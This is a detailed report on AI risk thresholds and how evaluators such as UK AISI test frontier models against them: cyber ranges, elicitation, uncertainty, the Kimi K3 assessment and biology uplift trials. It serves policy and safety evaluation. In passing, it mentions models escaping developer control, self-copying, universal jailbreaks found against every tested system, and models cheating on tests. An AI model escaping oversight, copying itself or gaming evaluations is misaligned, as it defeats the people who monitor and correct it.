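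The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Developers can improve a model without much more training computation by cleaning its training data or letting it reason for longer before it answers. A small model trained on biology might be more dangerous than a large one trained mostly on novels. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. The EU's law mostly works this way. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but may still release it.

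Experts are divided about even this modest use. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the OECD's network of AI experts and other researchers in September and October 2024. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement. The statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute averaged only 0.28 and divided the experts more than any other. They agreed much more strongly, with an average of 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

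Survey respondents also said whether compute thresholds should be used to identify systems that need further scrutiny. Those from the private sector averaged −0.17, and everyone else averaged 0.79. Private-sector respondents may know better how weakly compute predicts danger, or they may prefer less scrutiny. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Private-sector respondents were also a small group, about a fifth of those who gave their sector.

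Capability thresholds relate more directly to danger because they are based on what a model can do. But they can only be applied to a finished or nearly finished model, and the test results depend on how hard the testers try. The number of possible tests is also unlimited, so a developer can choose ones that suit it.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for shared thresholds based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity, which falls between compute and capability, measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a hacking test, a perplexity measurement doesn't need harder tasks each time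 models improve.

The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare with one another and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

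Altman and Brockman name a quantity and an action but no level, so for now they are proposing to agree on a threshold later. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor the model. InfoCom notes that they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

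### Limits on risk in other industries and in law

Older industries state some of their limits directly as risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have one such failure a century on average. British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. They call a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

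When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require companies to reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators then do not have to treat a risk just under the upper limit as harmless. Critics say the rule is vague and can discourage innovation.

UK AISI and the OECD invited people from the nuclear and aviation industries to their workshop on thresholds at the Paris summit, along with Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office and others. The OECD's summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, reports that participants doubted these figures could be carried over to AI, because frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

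They were right about the history, but a government cannot use it to decide which figure to borrow. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of the yearly probabilities that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people. These range from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A government that copied its limit from another industry could choose among figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

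For some AI risks, even the loosest of these limits would be hard to meet. British transport regulators consider a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for an event that kills 1,000 people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought that AI as good as a team of virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000. That increase is 120 times the British limit, for a much worse event. The comparison is rough, because the forecast covers the whole world and the transport limit covers one kind of activity. Still, a government that adopted such a limit would have to forbid a great deal or explain why it accepts more risk from AI than from chemical tankers.

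Regulators might have a good reason to accept more risk from some technologies than others, since larger benefits can justify more risk. But most regulators have copied their risk levels from one another rather than weighing costs and benefits. The maritime industry is an exception. It used aviation's safety record and revenue to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because a company's revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

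AI laws have so far set figures for severity but not for probability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon or escaping its developer's control.

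These details affect which incidents count. In the ransomware example, 20 ordinary attacks at $50m each cost $1bn a year, but no single attack comes near the limit. The rare $4bn attack that spreads to hundreds of hospitals is large enough. But a cyber-attack counts under SB 53 only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a gang directed closely might not qualify.

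OpenAI sets a far higher bar for severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's thresholds, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The $4bn attack would fall well short of that. Neither California nor OpenAI says how probable such a harm must be to be unacceptable. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a yearly chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

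### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they limit the harm itself. A company that uses a proxy may guard against a harmless ability and miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also let a company compare dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately, without a common unit, may tolerate ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without noticing, and spend its safety budget accordingly.

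A limit on risk also lets developers choose their own safeguards. A developer that has to keep the expected loss below a fixed sum can use whatever works best, rather than a filter that a regulator prescribed and that may be obsolete in a year. But the regulator then has to check the developer's estimate of that loss, which takes much more skill than checking that a filter is switched on.

Their main objection to risk thresholds is practical. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base a strict rule on them, while testers can measure capabilities with less uncertainty. They therefore recommend a compromise with three steps:

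1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's capabilities to the harm.
3. Use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that the capability threshold.

Evaluators then need only test the capability. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on power plants. According to Koessler and colleagues, AI companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is, a habit the method would also correct. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict, for instance where criminals have no access to the model.

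SB 53 has some of the same structure. The state defines the harm, and large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause it. But the law does not specify a probability for the harm, so developers cannot calculate the thresholds from the definition.

The experts in the OECD survey supported the compromise only mildly. Their average rating was 0.56 for using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and 1.22 for letting risk thresholds inform release decisions directly. The average was zero for barring a company from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold.

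They also worried almost equally about the two kinds of measurement. The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk scored 1.23 as a difficulty, and the limitations of model evaluations scored 1.21. This weakens the case for capability thresholds a little, since Koessler and colleagues rely on capabilities being easier to measure than risk. But the scores reflect whether a difficulty exists, not how large it is, and a test score that is off by ten points is a smaller problem than a risk estimate that is off by a factor of 100.

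The second step, deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold, has a deeper problem. Several participants in Paris pointed out that translating between the two is hard, and said that uncertainty about risk modelling had led developers to set thresholds in different ways. If the translation is unreliable, the capability threshold is subject to all the uncertainty it was meant to avoid.

### The ransomware calculation in reverse

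The ransomware example shows how uncertain this can be. Its assumptions were 200 attempts a year, a loss of $50m for each success, and a success rate of 2% plus 5% times the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. Suppose a government will tolerate at most $250m of added loss a year.

Without the model, four attacks succeed and the expected loss is $200m. Adding the tolerated $250m gives $450m, which allows nine successes in 200 attempts, or a success rate of 4.5%. The rate reaches 4.5% when the score is 50%, because the model then adds 2.5% (5% × 50%) to the 2% that succeed without it. The capability threshold is therefore a score of 50%, and a developer would need safeguards before releasing a model that scored higher.

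The developer also needs a margin below the threshold, like the buffer in the 2023 British guide. If the threshold is 50% and scores may rise by 10 points from one test to the next, the developer has to act at 40%.

Now suppose that easier attacks attract more criminals and attempts double to 400. The government will still tolerate at most nine successes, which is now a success rate of only 2.25%. The permitted score falls from 50% to 5%. With the same margin of 10 points, the threshold for action would be minus 5%, so the developer would have to act on every model.

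Other changes have equally large effects. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the original 200 attempts unless it says otherwise.

| Assumption changed | Highest score permitted |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Attempts double to 400 | 5% |
| Each success costs $250m | 10% |
| A perfect score adds 7.5 percentage points to the success rate | 33% |
| A perfect score adds only 2.5 points | 100% |
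| Each success costs $10m | No limit, since even a perfect score is tolerable |
| Gangs already have a free model that scores 50% | 100% |

These changes are unrelated to the new model. An institute might measure the model's score to within a few points and still not know whether to set the threshold at 5% or have no threshold at all. A threshold of 50% based on weak evidence is a guess about what criminals would do, even though it looks exact.

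The last row comes from a shifting baseline. The new model may add $250m on top of the $250m that the free model already adds. Each model stays within the limit, but together they add twice what the government said it would tolerate. A government that wants to prevent this has to fix the baseline at a particular date or limit the total.

A limit on the average loss can also leave the chance of a rare disaster too high. If one success in 100 costs $4bn, nine successes a year create a 9% chance of at least one such loss that year. If the government wanted to keep that chance below 5%, it could allow only five successes, and the permitted score would fall to 10%. Regulators in other industries often set several limits for this reason, allowing lower probabilities for accidents that kill more people.

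The calculation can also test whether the planned action is strong enough. If safeguards limit the model's help to one attempt in five, even a model with a perfect score adds only $100m at 200 attempts, so the safeguards are sufficient. At 400 attempts, they are sufficient only if the model scores 25% or less.

Koessler and colleagues' proposal still holds despite this, because they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, not dictate them. A developer that chose "50%" without any calculation would depend on the same guesses about criminals, and nobody would know what they were. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore publish the assumptions behind it and say which observations would change it. In the example, the government could promise to recalculate if the police recorded more than 250 attempts in a year. At 250 attempts, the permitted score would already be down to 32%.

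### How much margin to leave

The 10-point margin in the example covers only models' progress between tests. Tests may also miss some of a model's abilities, and safeguards may fail. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore recommend setting thresholds conservatively and prefer a "good, not perfect" threshold now to a better one later.

Several of their recommendations are specific enough to apply. The threshold for a model that anyone will be able to download might be halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later. If experts completed 80% of the hacking tasks, the developer would act when the model completed 40%. The recommendations also include setting some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, because users can often get round them. The threshold for self-copying should come several stages before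 a model has the full ability. UK AISI took this approach when it broke that ability down into smaller tasks.

They also suggest that, to account for uncertainty in a test result, evaluators could compare the threshold with the upper end of the likely range instead of the average. Suppose a model completes 42 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 50%. The model's true success rate could plausibly be between 32% and 52%, so it would count as having crossed the threshold. If it completed 168 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 42%, but the range would narrow to between 37% and 47%, and the model would stay below the threshold. Unlike a rule based on the average, this rule gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly.

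Wider margins delay more models that were safe, and deciding how many such delays are worth one avoided disaster is a value judgement. Raman and colleagues accept that a threshold can be too low. If a company had to stop whenever a test detected any increase in a dangerous ability, it would have an incentive to use insensitive tests. Raman and colleagues would treat small increases as a reason to investigate further and keep the strongest responses for "substantial" ones.

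They define "substantial" loosely, as more than detectable. They say a 10% improvement in accuracy might be detectable without being significant, but they do not say whether 20% would be enough. Some of their sample thresholds leave the number blank, such as an increase of "x%" in the reach of misinformation. They also propose thresholds for dangers that most companies leave out, including one for systems that could displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income to protect the people affected. Testing a model before release could not show whether it had crossed that threshold, because that depends on what governments do.

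### Where two judges could disagree

Companies' thresholds also rely on such words. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself. High capabilities "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm and require safeguards before release. Critical capabilities open a new kind of route and require safeguards even while the model is in development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it was still applying these thresholds that September.

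A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so it stays fixed. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which might mean a school biology course or a biology degree.

"Meaningful" is harder to define. In a hypothetical trial, 5% of novices complete the laboratory work with the tools of 2021 and 8% complete it with the model. Two judges could accept these figures and still disagree. One might decide that the help is not meaningful because 92% still fail. The other might decide that it is, because the success rate rose by more than half, so 3,000 more people in a group of 100,000 such novices could do the work. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating the smallest difference that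 counts as meaningful, but it would then have to defend that number in public.

One way for a model to reach the Critical level for cyber-attacks is to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The definition gives no number for "many", so it could mean five systems or 500. A judge who knows hospitals may consider an updated and monitored network hardened, while a judge from an intelligence agency may not. If an engineer chose the target and restarted the model twice after it crashed, the two could also disagree about whether that counts as human intervention.

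OpenAI has described this threshold in two ways. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold and explained that the model could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This description omits the words "critical" and "all severity levels", and it allows a person to intervene as long as they do not guide each step. A model could therefore meet this description without meeting the original one. The looser wording was cautious here because OpenAI was declaring the threshold crossed. A company that wanted to declare it uncrossed could tighten the wording just as easily.

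The standard of proof can matter more than any of these words. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Given the same test results, a judge who requires proof that the capability is present may decide that a model has not crossed the threshold, while a judge who requires proof that it is absent decides that it has. The definition refers to what a model "can" do but doesn't specify which proof is required. A threshold should therefore state the standard of proof.

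The **Critical threshold for self-improvement** is the most numerical of the three. A model reaches it by bringing about an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. People could still disagree about whether a new model was as big an improvement as o3 had been. A larger problem is that nobody can observe the result until those months have passed, when the danger has already arrived, and OpenAI itself calls the measure a lagging indicator. The earlier sign it offers as an alternative, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", is much vaguer.

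OpenAI specifies the required action clearly for High capabilities but less clearly for Critical ones. For Critical capabilities, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so it set the threshold before deciding what would allow work to resume. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism and expresses moderate concern about where the thresholds lie, especially for cyber-attacks.

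OpenAI wrote its thresholds and also decides what they mean. An internal group of its leaders recommends what safeguards are needed, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Vague wording does less harm when an independent body interprets it, as courts do with words like "reasonable".

### Who should choose the level

Of the 98 statements in the OECD survey, experts disagreed most with letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), and they also opposed governments doing so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as many worried that conflicts of interest could influence how people set them. To check whether a system has crossed a threshold, they preferred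 accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

These are opinions about how thresholds should work, not evidence that they do. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have suggested to participants that they were. Some participants questioned their suitability anyway. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one said of risk thresholds that nobody knows, or can agree on, how to determine the probability.

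The participants in Paris also wanted governments, developers, civil society and the public to be involved, and warned that a numerical threshold can hide the value judgements behind it. They noticed that developers' thresholds mostly cover the same dangers (weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomous AI) and were wary of groupthink.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues also want governments to set the limits and developers to prove that they meet them. A broad panel would struggle with a threshold such as "50% on a set of hacking tasks", because most of its members could not say what that score would mean for a hospital.

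An institute could translate each level of tolerated harm into a score and leave the choice of level to others. In the ransomware example, it could tell ministers that tolerating an extra $100m of losses a year means acting at a score of 20%, that $250m means acting at 50%, and that $500m means a model may complete every task before anyone has to act. It would also give the scores for 400 attempts, which are 5% or less for the first two losses and 30% for the third.

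## Testing a model against a threshold

To test a model against a threshold such as "50% on a set of hacking tasks", an institute picks a version of the model, agrees access with the developer, and chooses tasks that represent the danger. It then tries to get the model's best performance, scores the attempts, estimates how uncertain the score is, and reports the result. Choices at any of these steps can move the score across the threshold even if the model stays the same.

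### Which version, and on what terms

Developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train and refine it. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which also finished a second simulated attack that no earlier model had finished (UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). A result for an early checkpoint may therefore not hold for the version customers get, so a threshold should state which changes to a model require a new test.

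Developers grant access voluntarily, and the terms limit what testers can find. UK AISI runs its tests over a connection to the developer's model. It often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), although anyone who stole the model or downloaded an open-weight one could. In its 2026 work on cheating, it had full access to the written reasoning of some models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

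The same model can also perform differently depending on which company's computers run it, for instance because one company has compressed it to save money. A tester who unknowingly uses the weaker version will underestimate the model. Testers can check for this by first running a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

### Tasks that stand for the danger

The tasks have to represent the ability named in the threshold. According to NIST, many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. In July 2026 the Network (now NAAIMES) published a testing guide that begins with this problem. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to define the ability in advance, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately.

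Suppose that 70 of the 100 hacking tasks in the ransomware threshold involve finding flaws in software and 30 involve moving through a network. A model that found every flaw but could not move through a network would score 70%, well over the threshold, although it could not complete an attack by itself. It might still be very useful to a gang that already knows how to move through networks. A separate score for each skill would help readers tell what kind of danger the model poses.

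The members also recommend preregistration, in which a team writes down and approves its experiments and drafts its report before it starts work on the model. Otherwise, testers may decide which tasks were important after seeing which ones the model failed.

Many evaluators begin with public tests because these are free and others have already reported results on them. However, the questions may have been in a model's training data. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's description of the test's contents.

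### From question sets to trials with people

Tests differ in how closely they resemble the harm. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of results on more than 30 models, from nearly the whole range of tests.

The cheapest tests are question sets with automatic scoring. UK AISI has one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts, mostly with doctorates, averaged 38% on the biology questions. By 2025 the best models scored about 1.6 times as high, or about 61%.

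In a long written task, the model must produce a complete plan for a scientific procedure, and automatic graders score it from 1 to 10. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential. Models first produced workable plans in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that selected plans were feasible.

Other tasks require the model to act, for example by breaking into a single program and retrieving a hidden string of text. UK AISI's cyber suite has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On apprentice-level tasks, the best success rate rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. That year, a model also completed expert-level tasks for the first time. These tasks normally require a person with ten years of experience.

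The institute found a similar rise in the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best success rate on 11 evaluations of these skills went from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. But models did well mainly at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. Here too, the overall score doesn't show which step would stop the model.

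| Type of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model knows what an attacker would need to know | Whether anybody could put the answers to use |
| Long written tasks | Whether it can produce a complete, workable plan | Whether a beginner could carry out the plan |
| Tasks done by agents | Whether it can do one part of an attack by itself | Whether it could join the parts together |
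| Simulated networks | Whether it can carry an attack through many steps | How it would fare against alert defenders |
| Trials with people | Whether users do better with the model than without it | Whether a newer model would help them more |

The more realistic tests are also slower. A trial in which novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory cannot fit into the few weeks that an institute may have with an unreleased model. This makes thresholds about help to novices, such as OpenAI's for biological weapons, harder to apply. Evaluators must usually judge a new model from written tests and trials of older models.

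France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time to start with light tests and test further only where they find a signal, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This saves effort, but a light test that isn't sensitive enough could miss a real danger.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model that answers in one go may fail a task it could complete with better instructions and tools. Elicitation means finding those instructions and tools. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and correct its mistakes.

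UK AISI found that two weeks of experiments on the scaffold for one leading model raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If a threshold were set at 50%, a gain of that size could take a model that scored 42% past it. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the computation it needed with an unimproved one.

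Testers who keep adjusting the instructions until the model solves a particular set of tasks may add hints that help only with those tasks. The Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the set-up, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final test.

This makes the result less precise. With 100 tasks, about 25 would remain for the final test, and a score of 50% on 25 tasks is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 70%. An institute that wants a precise result on tasks it hasn't used for adjustment needs several hundred tasks, and realistic tasks are expensive to write. The members say that their percentages are only a rule of thumb and that an evaluator with very many tasks can use a smaller share for adjustment.

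Faults in the test can also lower the score. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI staff analysed 6,390 transcripts (records of agents at work) and found problems including refusals and faults in the agents' use of tools. An agent that gives up because a tool has crashed scores zero, like one that doesn't know how to proceed, so somebody has to read the transcripts to find out why an agent failed.

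Tightening the safety measures for a test may also make its new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. After the incident of July 2026, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter controls on internet access (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These controls protect people outside the institute, but they may also remove access that real attackers would have.

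### Scores and their uncertainty

A threshold that allows ten attempts per task also needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt. Its expected score is 20% if evaluators average the attempts, 89% if they count a task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, and below 1% if they require more than half to succeed. Counting a single success suits a scenario in which the attacker can easily retry. The average is a better guide if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

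Repeated attempts also make a result look more certain than it is if they are treated as independent. For the *Trends Report*, UK AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and calculated uncertainty from the differences between tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, always solving 44 of them and never solving the other 56. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give a likely range of 41% to 47%, which is below a threshold of 50%. But all ten attempts at each task had the same outcome, so the test provides only 100 independent results, and the correct range is about 34% to 54%. Under the cautious rule of comparing the upper end of the range with the threshold, the model has crossed it.

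Even this range covers only random variation in which tasks the institute chose, not the possibility that all the tasks are easier than real attacks or that a better scaffold would have raised every score.

Graders can also make mistakes. Another AI model often marks open-ended answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. The Network advises evaluators to check a representative sample of the marks against human judgement and to consider using several AI graders. If the graders consistently scored scientific plans one point too high on the ten-point scale, some plans that lack something essential would pass.

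### How quickly cyber capability has grown

UK AISI summarises a model's results on its narrow cyber tasks as a time horizon. Staff first work out how long each task would take a human expert. They timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 80%.

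Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means UK AISI expects it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble the institute's own and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens on each. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they are used to measure how much computation it uses.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a threshold were set at eight hours and the best model had reached one hour, anyone preparing safeguards would have three doublings left, which would take two years at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

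Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the tasks in its test were too short for models this capable. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six and GPT-5.5 solved five, so UK AISI could not see where either model would begin to fail.

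The earlier trend is fairly robust, since the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. METR's results on software engineering tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. This supports the trend because METR uses different tasks, although its method is much the same and would share any basic flaw. For instance, both METR and UK AISI assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, though UK AISI acknowledges that some tasks break this pattern.

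### Simulated attacks on networks

A model that can do each part of an attack may still fail when it has to combine them. UK AISI tests this in its cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and has seven steps.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance. A model that fails all ten attempts may still be dangerous, because one with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten in about 5% of such tests.

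The average number of steps completed is more informative than a count of complete attacks, since it distinguishes a model that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 30. But it can mislead, because the steps are not equally difficult and a model may stall for a long time at one of them.

The simulations are easier than real attacks in some ways. The agent starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists. In the ransomware scenario, the simulation leaves out the gang's initial break-in and the hospital's security staff. Success shows that a model could attack a small, badly defended network if somebody gave it a way in, but not how often it would succeed against a hospital.

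A model can also rank differently on narrow tasks than on simulated networks. UK AISI found that a recent open-weight model matched a leading closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. An institute that used only the narrow tasks would have overestimated how close the open model was to the frontier at sustained attacks.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

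The British and American institutes combined several of these methods in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make it open-weight by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (the US centre's name at the time) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The institutes used a public test with 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The model had to develop a way to exploit each flaw and earned credit for each stage it reached. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

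On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the strongest models, and the gaps were large enough to support that conclusion. Its absolute level of danger is less certain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even zero successes out of 41 does not rule out a small ability, since a model with a 7% chance of succeeding on each flaw would fail on all 41 about once in 20 tests. All the flaws were also in the same piece of software, so results on other software could differ.

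The institutes also combined results into an overall cyber score, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them if it gained 400 points. Kimi K3's overall score is less certain than other models' scores because it comes from the browser test alone. How the company hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

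They compared Kimi K3 with other models and did not say whether it had crossed any threshold. The comparison shows which models lead, and establishing that is one of the US centre's duties. A hospital or a minister would also want to know whether the model was dangerous enough to require action, and a model can be behind the leaders and still be that dangerous. Four other publicly released models, all closed, had already completed The Last Ones. Their developers could at least block an abusive customer, which nobody can do once a model's files are public.

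Safeguards on closed models need a separate test, especially where a threshold allows release only after the safeguards have withstood an attack. UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This is a large improvement in protection against biological misuse, but the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

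### Trials with people

Experiments with human participants come closest to measuring uplift directly. In one of UK AISI's studies, non-experts had to write a plan for a biological procedure. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet, with a likely range of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the frontier-model group would have.

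UK AISI also reports from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed.

The randomised trial by Active Site, published in early 2026, appears to contradict this. It included 153 novices, some with only the internet and others who also had AI models. About five people in the internet-only group completed all three laboratory tasks, compared with about four in the AI group, and the difference was not significant.

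Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured different things. A model can write most of a plan, but it cannot handle the equipment, and a beginner may fail through clumsiness or by missing a mistake that an expert would see. A better plan does not help if the person carrying it out fails at a later step.

Very few people met the trial's standard for success, which also made a difference hard to detect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four. The result is still evidence against a very large effect, because four or fewer successes would have been extremely unlikely if the true rate with AI had been the 27% that the median forecaster predicted.

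UK AISI's laboratory findings are harder to weigh. The *Trends Report* gives neither the number of participants nor the success rate of people without a model, so readers cannot tell how much the model added. The link between use and success may also arise because keen, well-organised people consult a model more often, and they would probably succeed more often even without it.

For practical laboratory work, the randomised trial is the stronger evidence because it assigned access to the AI models at random. It supports the view that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It cannot show what late-2026 models would do, or how much they would help someone with a biology degree.

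Trials can also show that a risk is smaller than other tests suggest. UK AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation. But when it compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet, both groups became better informed to almost exactly the same extent.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

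A genuine high score proves that a model can do something, but a low score may mean only that the testers stopped too soon. UK AISI explains that limits on an agent's computation used to make little difference because older models soon got stuck however long they ran, but newer models keep making progress.

In mid-2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of larger token budgets. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, four times the 2.5 million it had used to calculate time horizons. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours.

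The token limit affects the longest tasks most. In cyber and software work, a task that would take a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the most serious tasks first, and the model appears to lack the ability to do them.

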